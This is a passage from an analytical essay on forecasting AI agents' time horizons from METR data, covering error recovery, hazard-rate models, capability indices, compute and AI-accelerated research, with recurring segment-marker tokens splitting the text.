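When recovery switches on, the horizon grows tenfold in a single row and then goes back to doubling, because cutting the share of unrecovered errors to a tenth adds 3.3 doublings only once. A forecaster who saw only the first four rows would have good reason to think that growth was superexponential, but it is exponential in the rows that follow. The horizon that eventually becomes infinite stays below the steadily exponential one until the second-last row.

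#### Does recovery improve with ability?

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, labelled 1,403 errors made by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents fixed just over half of them without help, usually within two or three steps. On desktop tasks where all three compared models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%.

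The unrecovered share therefore fell from 56% to 36%, which on its own would make the horizon 1.6 times as long, or add two-thirds of a doubling. Anthropic released the two models seven months apart, enough time for about 1.6 doublings at METR's doubling time of 131 days. Better recovery could then explain around two-fifths of the growth, which corresponds to a k of about 0.7. This figure is very rough because it comes from two models and a different kind of task from METR's.

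The same data support the idea that one unrecovered error can make a task fail. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they fixed all their errors, 18% of those in which they fixed only some, and 21% of those in which they fixed none. Some of this gap probably arises because easy tasks are easier to finish and their errors are easier to fix.

Other results are less encouraging. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from only 19% of its faulty steps on two tests of tool use. That would fit with recovery rising with ability, but the tasks and grading differ too much for a direct comparison. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes an experiment in which recovery fell as ability rose. GPT-3.5 got 66% of answers right and corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model got 94% right and corrected only 16.7%.

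A likely reason is that a strong model's remaining errors are the hard ones. After correction, the strong model still had only about 5% of its answers wrong, compared with 25% for GPT-3.5. In the formula, these figures give a k of about −0.06, so horizons would grow slightly more slowly than per-step accuracy alone implies. The figures come from single answers rather than steps in a long task, where an agent can run its code and see that something broke. But they show that a forecaster can't assume k is positive.

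#### A single burst

Models seem to have learned some kinds of recovery quickly. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only two. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with eight for GPT-4, so one kind of failure partly replaced another. The tasks that o1 failed were also harder.

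Reasoning before answering gave another jump. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, without writing out its reasoning, couldn't complete even four steps of their running-total task in a single turn, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed more than 100. That is well over four doublings from a change in method that can be made only once.

Agents could probably recover from more of their errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude examine 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. So in about 63% of all the failures, the agents had evidence of the error and didn't use it. If they had caught and fixed all of these errors, the hazard rate would have fallen by 63% and the horizon would have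 been 2.7 times as long, a gain of 1.4 doublings. This is an upper limit on the gain from acting on such evidence, since noticing an error doesn't guarantee fixing it.

#### Perfect recovery

In this model, the error rate never reaches zero at any finite ability, so the horizon can become infinite only if recovery becomes perfect. Wang and colleagues describe a simple model that shows how demanding this is. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability q. While the error is there, the agent fixes it with probability r at each step, or it does irreversible damage with probability b. The share of errors that end up fatal is

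u = b / (b + r)

With q at 3%, b at 5% and no recovery, half of all runs are still going after 44 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of fixing an error at each step, that number rises to about 153. But r can't be more than 1 − b, so u can't be less than b. However good the agent is at repairs, its horizon stays finite as long as some errors do irreversible damage before it can react, such as making a wrong payment, sending a wrong email or deleting a file that has no backup.

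Noticing and correcting mistakes is a large part of what Kokotajlo and Lifland mean by agency, and an agent that learns to do it well gets a longer horizon. But in the step model, each doubling is easier than the last only if recovery keeps improving at an increasing rate. If the unrecovered share fell as e^(−kθ²), for example, growth would be superexponential, though the horizon would still be finite at every date. If recovery improves quickly and then levels off, the horizon should grow faster for a while and then return to its old doubling time.

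### Falling hazards

A constant hazard rate is the simplest assumption, and the data allow a test of it. The Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines wear out, adds one number, the shape κ:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is less than 1, and rises if κ is more than 1.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a κ below 1 for every AI system. According to Zhao, κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading systems and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord gave up the constant-hazard model because of Hamilton's result, persuaded less by the better fit than by the fact that κ was significantly below 1 for every system.

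A falling hazard rate would also explain the gap between 50% and 80% horizons. Even without differences between tasks, a κ of 0.7 makes the 50% horizon five times the 80% horizon. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord points out that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

If the hazard rate does fall within tasks, each doubling of the horizon requires a smaller gain in per-step ability, 0.69κ logits, because the second half of a long task carries less risk than the first. With a κ of 0.6 and an error rate that falls to an eighth every year, the horizon doubles every 2.4 months instead of every four. D is still a straight line, though, and the horizon stays finite because the cumulative hazard still grows without limit as tasks get longer. Growth would speed up if κ fell over time, but Ord saw little change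 in κ as systems improved. Almost all the progress came from changes in the curve's other parameter, which lower the hazard rate by the same factor throughout a task.

### Separating falling hazards from differences between tasks

Hamilton's result has another explanation. The agent with a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 25 hours on the other half has a constant hazard rate on each task. But the average hazard rate among runs that haven't failed falls from 0.36 per hour at the start to 0.09 per hour at the 50% horizon, because by then the surviving runs are nearly all on easy tasks.

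Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao later proved that METR's logistic curve could come from tasks whose hazard rates are constant but differ from task to task, whenever the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon. The curve could also come from hazard rates that rise within every task, if the differences between tasks are large enough. Even perfect measurements of the curve couldn't distinguish these explanations. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard rate, and a Weibull fit still returned a κ of 0.53.

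#### What repeated runs add

Zhao's remedy is to run the agent on the same task more than once. If a task has a constant hazard rate λ and takes people time t, one run succeeds with probability e^(−λt), and two runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This equality holds for every λ, so it also holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks.

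If the hazard rate is constant, the curve for succeeding on both of two attempts is the ordinary success curve shifted left by one doubling of task length. If the hazard rate falls during a task, doubling the length less than doubles the cumulative hazard, so the curve shifts by more than one doubling. If the hazard rate rises, the curve shifts by less than one doubling.

METR has published the results of individual runs for its suites of 170 and 228 tasks. For the five strongest systems tested on the older suite, Zhao estimated shifts of 0.24 to 0.43 doublings, using only pairs of runs that started at different times so that temporary technical problems wouldn't affect both runs. GPT-5's shift was 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.54. All five intervals were entirely below one, which points to rising hazard rates. In the main analyses of both suites, Zhao found no system with an interval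 entirely above one, so there was no support for hazard rates falling within tasks.

A simpler comparison gives a similar answer. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that the horizon for succeeding four times out of four is about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With constant hazard rates, it would be four times shorter.

The evidence for rising hazard rates is weaker than the evidence against falling ones. On the newer suite, only three of the five strong systems with enough data had intervals below one. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten strongest systems had intervals below one. Runs of the same task may also fail together for reasons unrelated to its difficulty, which would make the shift look too small.

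To describe any of this as a hazard rate within a task, Zhao also has to assume that a 30-minute task is like the first half of a one-hour task. METR never tests the same task at two lengths, so its data can't show whether that is true. A small shift might mean that errors accumulate as an agent works, or only that difficulty grows faster than human time. To tell these apart, someone would have to run agents many times on both the opening part of a task and the whole task.

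The uncertainty about κ matters most to a forecaster who starts from an error rate per step. A shift of half a doubling corresponds to a κ of 2, and each doubling of the horizon then requires 1.4 logits. If the error rate falls to an eighth every year, the doubling time is eight months, compared with 2.4 months for a falling hazard like Hamilton's. Both are consistent with the same success curve. Estimating the logits required per doubling from horizons that METR has already measured is much safer than estimating them from how often agents make errors.

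### Sourbut's missing subtasks

An agent can also fail because it can't do part of the task, rather than because it makes a mistake. *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?* (Sourbut, 2026) treats human time as a rough count of the separate things a task requires. The chance of success on a task with n requirements is (1 − P)^n. This is the step formula again, but P is now the share of possible subtasks that the agent can't yet do. The 50% horizon is about 0.69 / P requirements, so it doubles whenever P halves.

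Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same task in METR's data usually have the same outcome. Missing skills fit this much better than random slips do. If every failure were a random slip, an agent that succeeds half the time on a task would succeed on some runs and fail on others, whereas an agent that lacks a necessary skill fails every time. In Zhao's terms, random slips at a constant rate give a shift of one doubling and missing skills give a shift of zero. Most of the estimates are in between, so agents probably fail in both ways. An agent can recover from a slip by trying again, but it can't recover from a missing skill unless it can learn that skill along the way.

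Sourbut's best guess is that P shrinks because developers train on more and more relevant data. If the data grows exponentially and P falls as a power of it, the horizon grows exponentially. Suppose horizons grow eightfold a year while relevant data grows tenfold. Under the same power law, the horizon would double every 6.6 months if data growth slowed to fourfold a year, and every two years or so, slightly less, if it slowed to 1.5-fold. Sourbut expects such a slowdown "quite soon", because generating practice data for coding and maths takes computing power, and spending on it can't keep growing tenfold a year.

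The main objection is that nobody has measured P. Sourbut infers that it falls exponentially from the fact that horizons grow exponentially, so the account partly restates the trend it is meant to explain. Sourbut is also unsure why P falls this way, and says the account doesn't easily explain why agents do better when they reason for longer. Still, the account makes the testable prediction that horizons should grow more slowly in fields where relevant training data grows more slowly.

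It also allows the horizon to become infinite without perfect recovery. Sourbut notes that longer tasks may repeat the same activities, so the number of different requirements would grow more slowly than human time. If that number stopped growing at 1,000, a system that could do more than 99.93% of subtasks would complete more than half of tasks of any length. Counting requirements could therefore test Kokotajlo's claim that long tasks need few new skills. Sourbut also notes that planning and coordinating the whole job may get harder as tasks get longer, which is a reason to doubt the claim.

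## Telling an easier scale from faster progress

The doubling time is D′ / r, so it falls if each further doubling of task length needs a smaller gain in ability (a lower D′) or if ability grows faster (a higher r). A chart of horizons against release dates can't separate these two causes, because both make the trend bend upward.

### Plotting the horizon against ability

Plotting log2 h against an ability score that doesn't use human times separates an easier scale from faster progress. The plot doesn't use dates, so its slope is 1 / D′ however fast progress is. If the points lie on a straight line, D′ hasn't changed, and any acceleration comes from ability. If the points bend upward, the scale is getting easier.

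The two invented series below have the same horizons on the same dates:

| Month | Horizon | Ability if progress is speeding up | Ability if the scale is getting easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 hours | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 11 | 4 hours | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 8 hours | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 16 hours | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 32 hours | 3.0 | 2.0 |

In both series, the doubling time falls from six months to two. In the faster-progress series, every doubling takes 0.6 logits, so the plot of log time horizon against ability is straight, and the rate of ability growth, r, triples from 1.2 to 3.6 logits a year. In the easier-scale series, r stays at 1.2 logits a year, but successive doublings take 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 logits, so the plot bends upward.

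The two series diverge once the cause of the acceleration stops. If ability growth in the faster-progress series drops back to 1.2 logits a year after month 20, the horizon doubles every six months again and a year later reaches 128 hours. If D stops flattening at month 20 in the easier-scale series, each doubling still takes only 0.2 logits, so the horizon keeps doubling every two months and reaches 2,048 hours over the same year.

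Success rates on short tasks also differ between the two series. If one-hour tasks have a difficulty of zero, the last system completes 95% of them in the faster-progress series and 88% in the easier-scale series. A forecaster with results on a fixed set of tasks can therefore run a version of the test without an index, at least until success rates get so close to 100% that faulty tasks cause most of the failures.

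The bend could be hard to see in real data. A straight line from the first to the last point of the easier-scale series is at most 0.75 doublings, a factor of 1.7, away from the points in between. METR's historical error bars on a single system's horizon are a factor of two in each direction, so the test needs many systems.

A flaw in the ability score can also cause a bend. Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no index of AI capability is sure to have equal units. If an index runs out of hard questions, for example, the strongest systems' scores bunch together, and the plot bends upward even if D is straight. Someone who extrapolates that index must still account for the bend when converting scores into horizons, but can't take it as evidence that long tasks require few new skills.

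### How the measured doubling time has changed

In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which uses the suite of 228 tasks. The table compares its doubling times with those from the original 170 tasks and includes 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Systems included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All years | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
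| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't retest its three oldest systems, so the 197-day figure uses old estimates for those three and new estimates for the rest. On both suites, the doubling time is shorter for more recent systems.

But the choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time, which fell by a fifth for systems since 2023 when METR changed its task suite. METR's estimate of the time horizon for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. This raised the number of doublings between them from 5.1 to 6.5, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A similar drop in doubling time between any two suites is therefore weak evidence of faster progress.

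Doubling times over short periods are even less reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours. Those two systems alone imply a doubling time of about two months. But Cotra gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so the doubling time could be as short as three weeks, or the horizon might not have grown at all.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, on a suite with longer tasks. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold a year. The figure falls between the doubling times of 131 and 89 days in Time Horizon 1.1, so it isn't clear evidence that the doubling time shortened further during 2026. The update also includes a separate capability index, the MCI. An index like this could provide the ability scores for the test, but the test would be independent only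 if the index and the horizons were measured on different tasks.

If the slope D′ is 0.6 logits per doubling, a doubling time of 3.6 months implies ability growth of 2.0 logits a year, compared with 1.1 from 2019 to 2025. If ability had kept growing at 1.1 logits a year, D′ would have to be about 0.33.

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon helps distinguish these explanations. It is 5 if D′ is 0.6, but would be about 18 if D′ were 0.33. If D is flattening, the ratio would be somewhat below 18, because the 80% horizon is further down the curve, where D is steeper. METR's common-slope fit for Opus 4.6 gave a ratio of 5.2, and the highest of the individual ratios listed earlier was 10.6, for Opus 4.5. These ratios are noisy, but they favour faster growth in ability.

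In METR's standard estimates, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons was unusually wide for Opus 4.6. A reader of *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post about the new figures, noticed that the model's 80% horizon lay on the line through o3 and GPT-5.2, while the 50% horizon was growing much faster. A slowdown in ability alone would have slowed both. A flatter D at long task lengths could widen the gap, but so could noise in the 50% horizon. Other readers thought noise was more likely, and some METR staff reportedly suspected it too.

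### What the Epoch Capabilities Index adds

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per system, using the same principle as item response theory. Systems don't all need to have taken the same benchmarks, and the score doesn't use human completion times. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version with better-justified uncertainty estimates.

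Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares the ECI with three other measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early data for each measure. They then checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those from the next six months, and repeated this as they added data.

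The ECI, the log horizon and the maths index had all accelerated. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for models that reason before answering and one for models that don't. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the new growth rate is uncertain.

If D had flattened while ability rose steadily, the time horizon would have accelerated but the ECI and the maths index would not have. Both indices did accelerate, which is good evidence that r rose.

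Published growth rates also give a rough estimate of how much D′ changed:

speed-up in horizon = speed-up in ability × (old D′ / new D′)

*METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half, and that progress on the ECI also became roughly twice as fast. Both sped up by the same factor, so D′ didn't change. The answer is less certain with Epoch AI's range of two to three. D′ fell by a third if ability sped up twofold and the horizon threefold, but rose by half if those factors are swapped.

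By contrast, a single straight line fitted the WeirdML index best, so a plot of log horizon against WeirdML would bend upward. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in its trend hard to detect.

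These results show that an ability score must cover the same kind of work as the horizon. If agentic coding improves faster than everything else, a plot of coding horizons against a broad index will bend upward even if D for coding tasks is straight. The ECI may have this problem. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares it with an index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. His best guess is that Anthropic's index has more agentic and coding tasks, while maths drives more of the ECI at the top end.

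### When the two measures share data

Using the same kind of work for both measures creates a different problem if they also share data. A system that happens to do well on a few long tasks then gets both a higher ability estimate and a longer horizon, which keeps its point close to the line.

METR's log horizon is also nearly an ability score, so the match can't show whether D is straight. It does show that most of the acceleration on METR's chart comes from faster growth in ability on METR's tasks. Even if all the misfit came from one smooth bend, with systems spread evenly along the log scale, the logits per doubling would be only about a fifth lower in the upper half of the range than in the lower half. With ability rising steadily, that would shorten the doubling time by about a fifth, but METR's doubling time fell by more than a third, from 207 days to 131.

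Horizons calculated from ECI scores can't be used for the test, because they lie on the assumed conversion curve by construction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such a reconstruction with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. The reconstruction puts the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's.

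A constant ratio between the two kinds of horizon wouldn't affect the doubling time. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. Messy research work may have a steeper D than benchmark tasks, or AI systems may be improving at it more slowly. Distinguishing these explanations would require an ability score and a measured horizon for the same internal work.

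### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

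The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025 it has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The factor is only 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

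METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't easily judge how strongly it supports the central estimate.

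This speed-up would come on top of the one that Epoch AI found, because METR's comparison period already includes the first year of reasoning models. If D is straight, the speed-up should shorten the doubling time of horizons by the same factor. The doubling time of 89 days for systems since 2024 covers nearly the same period as METR's comparison, and dividing it by 1.9 gives 47 days. The confidence interval for AECI gives a range of 32 to 59 days. D is probably steeper at long task lengths if Anthropic's horizons have doubled more slowly than this since October 2025, and flatter if they have doubled faster.

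A trend line fitted over several years responds slowly to one fast year, which may explain why the November doubling time of 110 days looks much too long. If the horizon doubled every 131 days for three years and then every 69 days for one, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced releases would give a doubling time of about 115 days. A fair comparison would use only systems released since October 2025, whose horizons are the hardest to measure.

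Even with accurate horizon measurements, the uncertainty in AECI would hide a gradual change in D. If each doubling took 10% less ability than the last, the doubling time would fall by about 30% over a year with three or four doublings. The uncertainty range of 32 to 59 days is wider than that.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt tasks and rewards it when it succeeds. Reinforcement learning used only a small part of the training budget at first, so developers could increase spending on it much faster than their total spending. *METR Time Horizons* argues that this explains why horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025, and that the faster growth can't last.

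Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 5% of the training budget and grows tenfold a year, while the budget grows 3.5-fold. It would use up the entire budget in less than three years, and after that could grow no faster than the budget. The post predicted that growth in horizons would start to slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would stay about ten times longer than on the old trend, or two years ahead of it. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 shows no sign so far of a return to seven months.

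The pattern across benchmarks fits this explanation well. The measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. But developers also began using more computing power to run models at about the same time, and Epoch AI can't separate the two effects. The timing doesn't fit perfectly either, since *METR Time Horizons* dates the ECI's acceleration to early 2024, several months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

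More spending on reinforcement learning didn't produce the sudden jump that some had expected in 2025. ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that systems might reach eight-hour horizons by that August, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Progress was fairly smooth, though faster than before, with the doubling time falling from 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025.

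If this cause fades, the horizon, the ECI and the maths index should all slow at about the same time. WeirdML, which never accelerated, should hardly change.

### Training compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out how horizons depend on computing power. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, here training compute times the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total,

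growth in log horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in log compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%, and λ/β is the percentage by which algorithms improve when experimental compute grows by 1%. Since both horizons and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that γ was constant. If compute then grows half as fast on a log scale, horizons do too, and their doubling time doubles.

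Assuming that γ is constant is much like assuming that D is a straight line. If ability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, γ is inversely proportional to D′, the slope of D, so γ would rise if D flattened.

This suggests running the test with log training compute instead of the ability score. Whitfill and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families in which models of different sizes share nearly the same algorithms. A common slope explained 91% of the variation in log horizon within each combination of model family and benchmark, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The points levelled off slightly at the top, which is the opposite of what a flattening D would produce. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which uses extra compute inefficiently. After a correction for this, the common slope explained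 95%.

The evidence is limited, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and their direct measurements of Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. The models also date from 2024, so the results don't show whether D bends at task lengths of many hours.

Faster growth in compute doesn't seem to explain the recent acceleration in time horizons. Compute and time horizons both used to grow three- to fourfold a year. Time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, but compute growth hasn't increased to match. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the reason for Anthropic's acceleration.

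Slower compute growth could still reduce r. OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, this delays one-month horizons from 2029 to 2033. If compute grew half as fast and horizon growth slowed in proportion, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months. The ECI would also rise more slowly, because ability would be growing more slowly. But the model leaves out AI doing research, which could make up for some of the missing compute.

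### AI doing AI research

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double.

AI can speed up work on algorithms without making training compute grow faster. If training compute normally provides a third of progress, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If it provides half, they must improve three times as fast. Research also needs compute for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, and only labour increases, then making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, because the required increase in labour is the square of the speed-up.

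This is enough only at the start. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more labour to keep finding new ones at the same pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers now need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

Ability growth can therefore slow even if AI remains just as useful to researchers. In an extension of the compute model by Whitfill and colleagues that includes labour, the long-run pace of algorithmic progress depends on how fast labour grows, not on how much of it there is. Suppose AI makes labour ten times as productive and then stops improving as a researcher. If labour and experiments matter equally and λ/β is 1, algorithms eventually become √10, or about 3.2, times as efficient as they would have been. With effective compute growing tenfold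 a year, that is a one-time gain of half a year's progress, after which r returns to its old value.

If AI keeps getting better at research, r can keep rising. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which higher ability provides more research labour, which increases total research effort and raises ability again. Davidson thinks a doubling of progress without a shortage of compute for experiments rules out the strongest claims that such shortages would hold research back. But a shortage could still appear later, and some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, which needs no extra research effort.

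### If the acceleration fades

All three causes affect r, so a forecaster can tell whether they are fading or D is changing by tracking the horizon and an ability index together. The table assumes that only one thing changes at a time.

| Change | Doubling time of the horizon | Yearly gain on an ability index |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning can no longer grow faster than total compute | Lengthens toward seven months | Shrinks |
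| Compute growth slows | Lengthens in proportion | Shrinks |
| AI stops getting better at research | Lengthens toward its old value | Shrinks |
| D stops flattening | Stays at its new, shorter value | Stays the same |
| D becomes steeper at long lengths | Lengthens | Stays the same |

In practice, r and D could change together. If ability growth fell from 2.0 to 1.1 logits a year and the horizon still doubled every 3.6 months, D′ would have to fall from 0.6 to 0.33. METR's chart would show an unbroken exponential trend even though ability growth had nearly halved.

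## Choosing a trajectory and extrapolating it

Several curves fit METR's time horizons about equally well, so forecasters have to choose one to predict when AI will reach a given horizon. For a one-month horizon, which is only a few doublings away, the choice usually changes the predicted date by months. Some forecasters think a system needs a horizon of decades or more to automate coding, and for horizons that long the choice changes the date by years.

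### Four curves through the same data

In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability. In the linear trend, ability rises by the same amount every year. In the quadratic trend, the yearly gain grows steadily. The power law can speed up or slow down, depending on its exponent. The saturating trend is an S-curve with a ceiling.

Moss scored how well each shape predicted individual results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, and by about three when the data included older systems. But leaving out one result barely tests the trend over time, because a system's other results already show roughly how able it is. Leaving out the newest systems would be a harder test of the trend.

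The forecasts differ much more than the scores. The table shows the forecast dates for 50% horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals). Moss mentions 125 years as a horizon that automated coding might require in the AI Futures Project's model.

| Ability trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
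| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The average dates that the three rising trends give for reaching a one-month time horizon span ten months. For a 125-year horizon, they span more than two and a half years. The true uncertainty is larger, because Moss treated the human task times as exact.

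Moss also tried a trend in which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The analysis was Bayesian, so it started with a prior guess about that date and revised it using the data, but the guess hardly changed. METR's results therefore contain almost no information about when, or whether, the horizon becomes infinite. They do count against subexponential growth, since Moss found no support for it and the fitted power law was superexponential.

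All the acceleration in these trends is in θ, because Moss kept D straight. A bent D could produce the same horizons. If ability rises quadratically and D is straight, log2 h grows quadratically. It also grows quadratically if ability rises steadily and D follows a square root. In general, steady ability produces any rising path x(t) of the log horizon if

D(x(t)) = θ₀ + rt

Swapping the axes of the horizon chart shows how long the horizon took to reach each length, and multiplying those times by r gives this D.

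The delay between the 50% and 80% horizons reaching a given length could help to tell the two explanations apart, since it stays constant if ability rises steadily and shrinks if ability accelerates. For tasks of average difficulty, Moss's quadratic trend gives a delay of three months at the one-month threshold and two months at the 125-year threshold. The linear trend gives a constant delay of five months.

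### An inflection point in 2025?

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that horizons may soon level off. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was June 6, 2025. The curve typically missed a system's horizon by about five minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential.

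The S-curve is fitted by minimising squared errors in minutes, so it mostly describes the last few systems. Predicting half of GPT-2's two-second horizon is an error of one second, while predicting half of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's is an error of 80 minutes. Once squared, the second error counts 23 million times as much as the first, although both predictions are too low by a factor of two.

It also failed quickly. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. Here that point is mid-2025, when the best systems had horizons of about two hours, so the ceiling must be around four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last system in the data, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with about 12 hours, and even the lower end of Cotra's interval for it, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

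Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which the horizon is two factors multiplied together: the base model's contribution and the boost from training it to reason. Each follows its own S-curve. The base model's inflection point is in November 2024 and the boost's is in June 2026, so the forecast stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026. Little growth is possible after that, because the boost can at most double from its inflection point and the base model, well past its own, can probably add only a little more. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would double between the boost's inflection point and late September 2026.

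METR's November figures show no such plateau, but a few flat months at the end would barely change a trend line fitted over several years. METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence, because METR estimated that the company's progress in October 2026 was about twice the earlier rate, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau that began in the summer.

The general argument is stronger than either fit. Suppose four technologies multiply together to give the horizon, and each alone would double it every 16 months. Together they double it every four months. The doubling time rises to just over five months when one technology levels off, to eight months when a second does, and to 16 months when a third does. Exponential growth then continues only if new technologies arrive as the old ones level off. Ge and colleagues accept that this may happen, but they don't think anyone can settle whether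 it will by fitting curves to horizons.

### The AI 2027 curve

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the scenario AI 2027, is the best-known superexponential forecast. It predicts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolates METR's 80% horizon, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months in March 2025. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

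Let T be the length of the first doubling and s the share by which each one shortens. Then n doublings take

t = T + T(1 − s) + T(1 − s)² + … = T × [1 − (1 − s)^n] / s

Solving for n and raising 2 to that power gives the horizon at time t:

h = h₀ × (1 − t/t*)^(−k)

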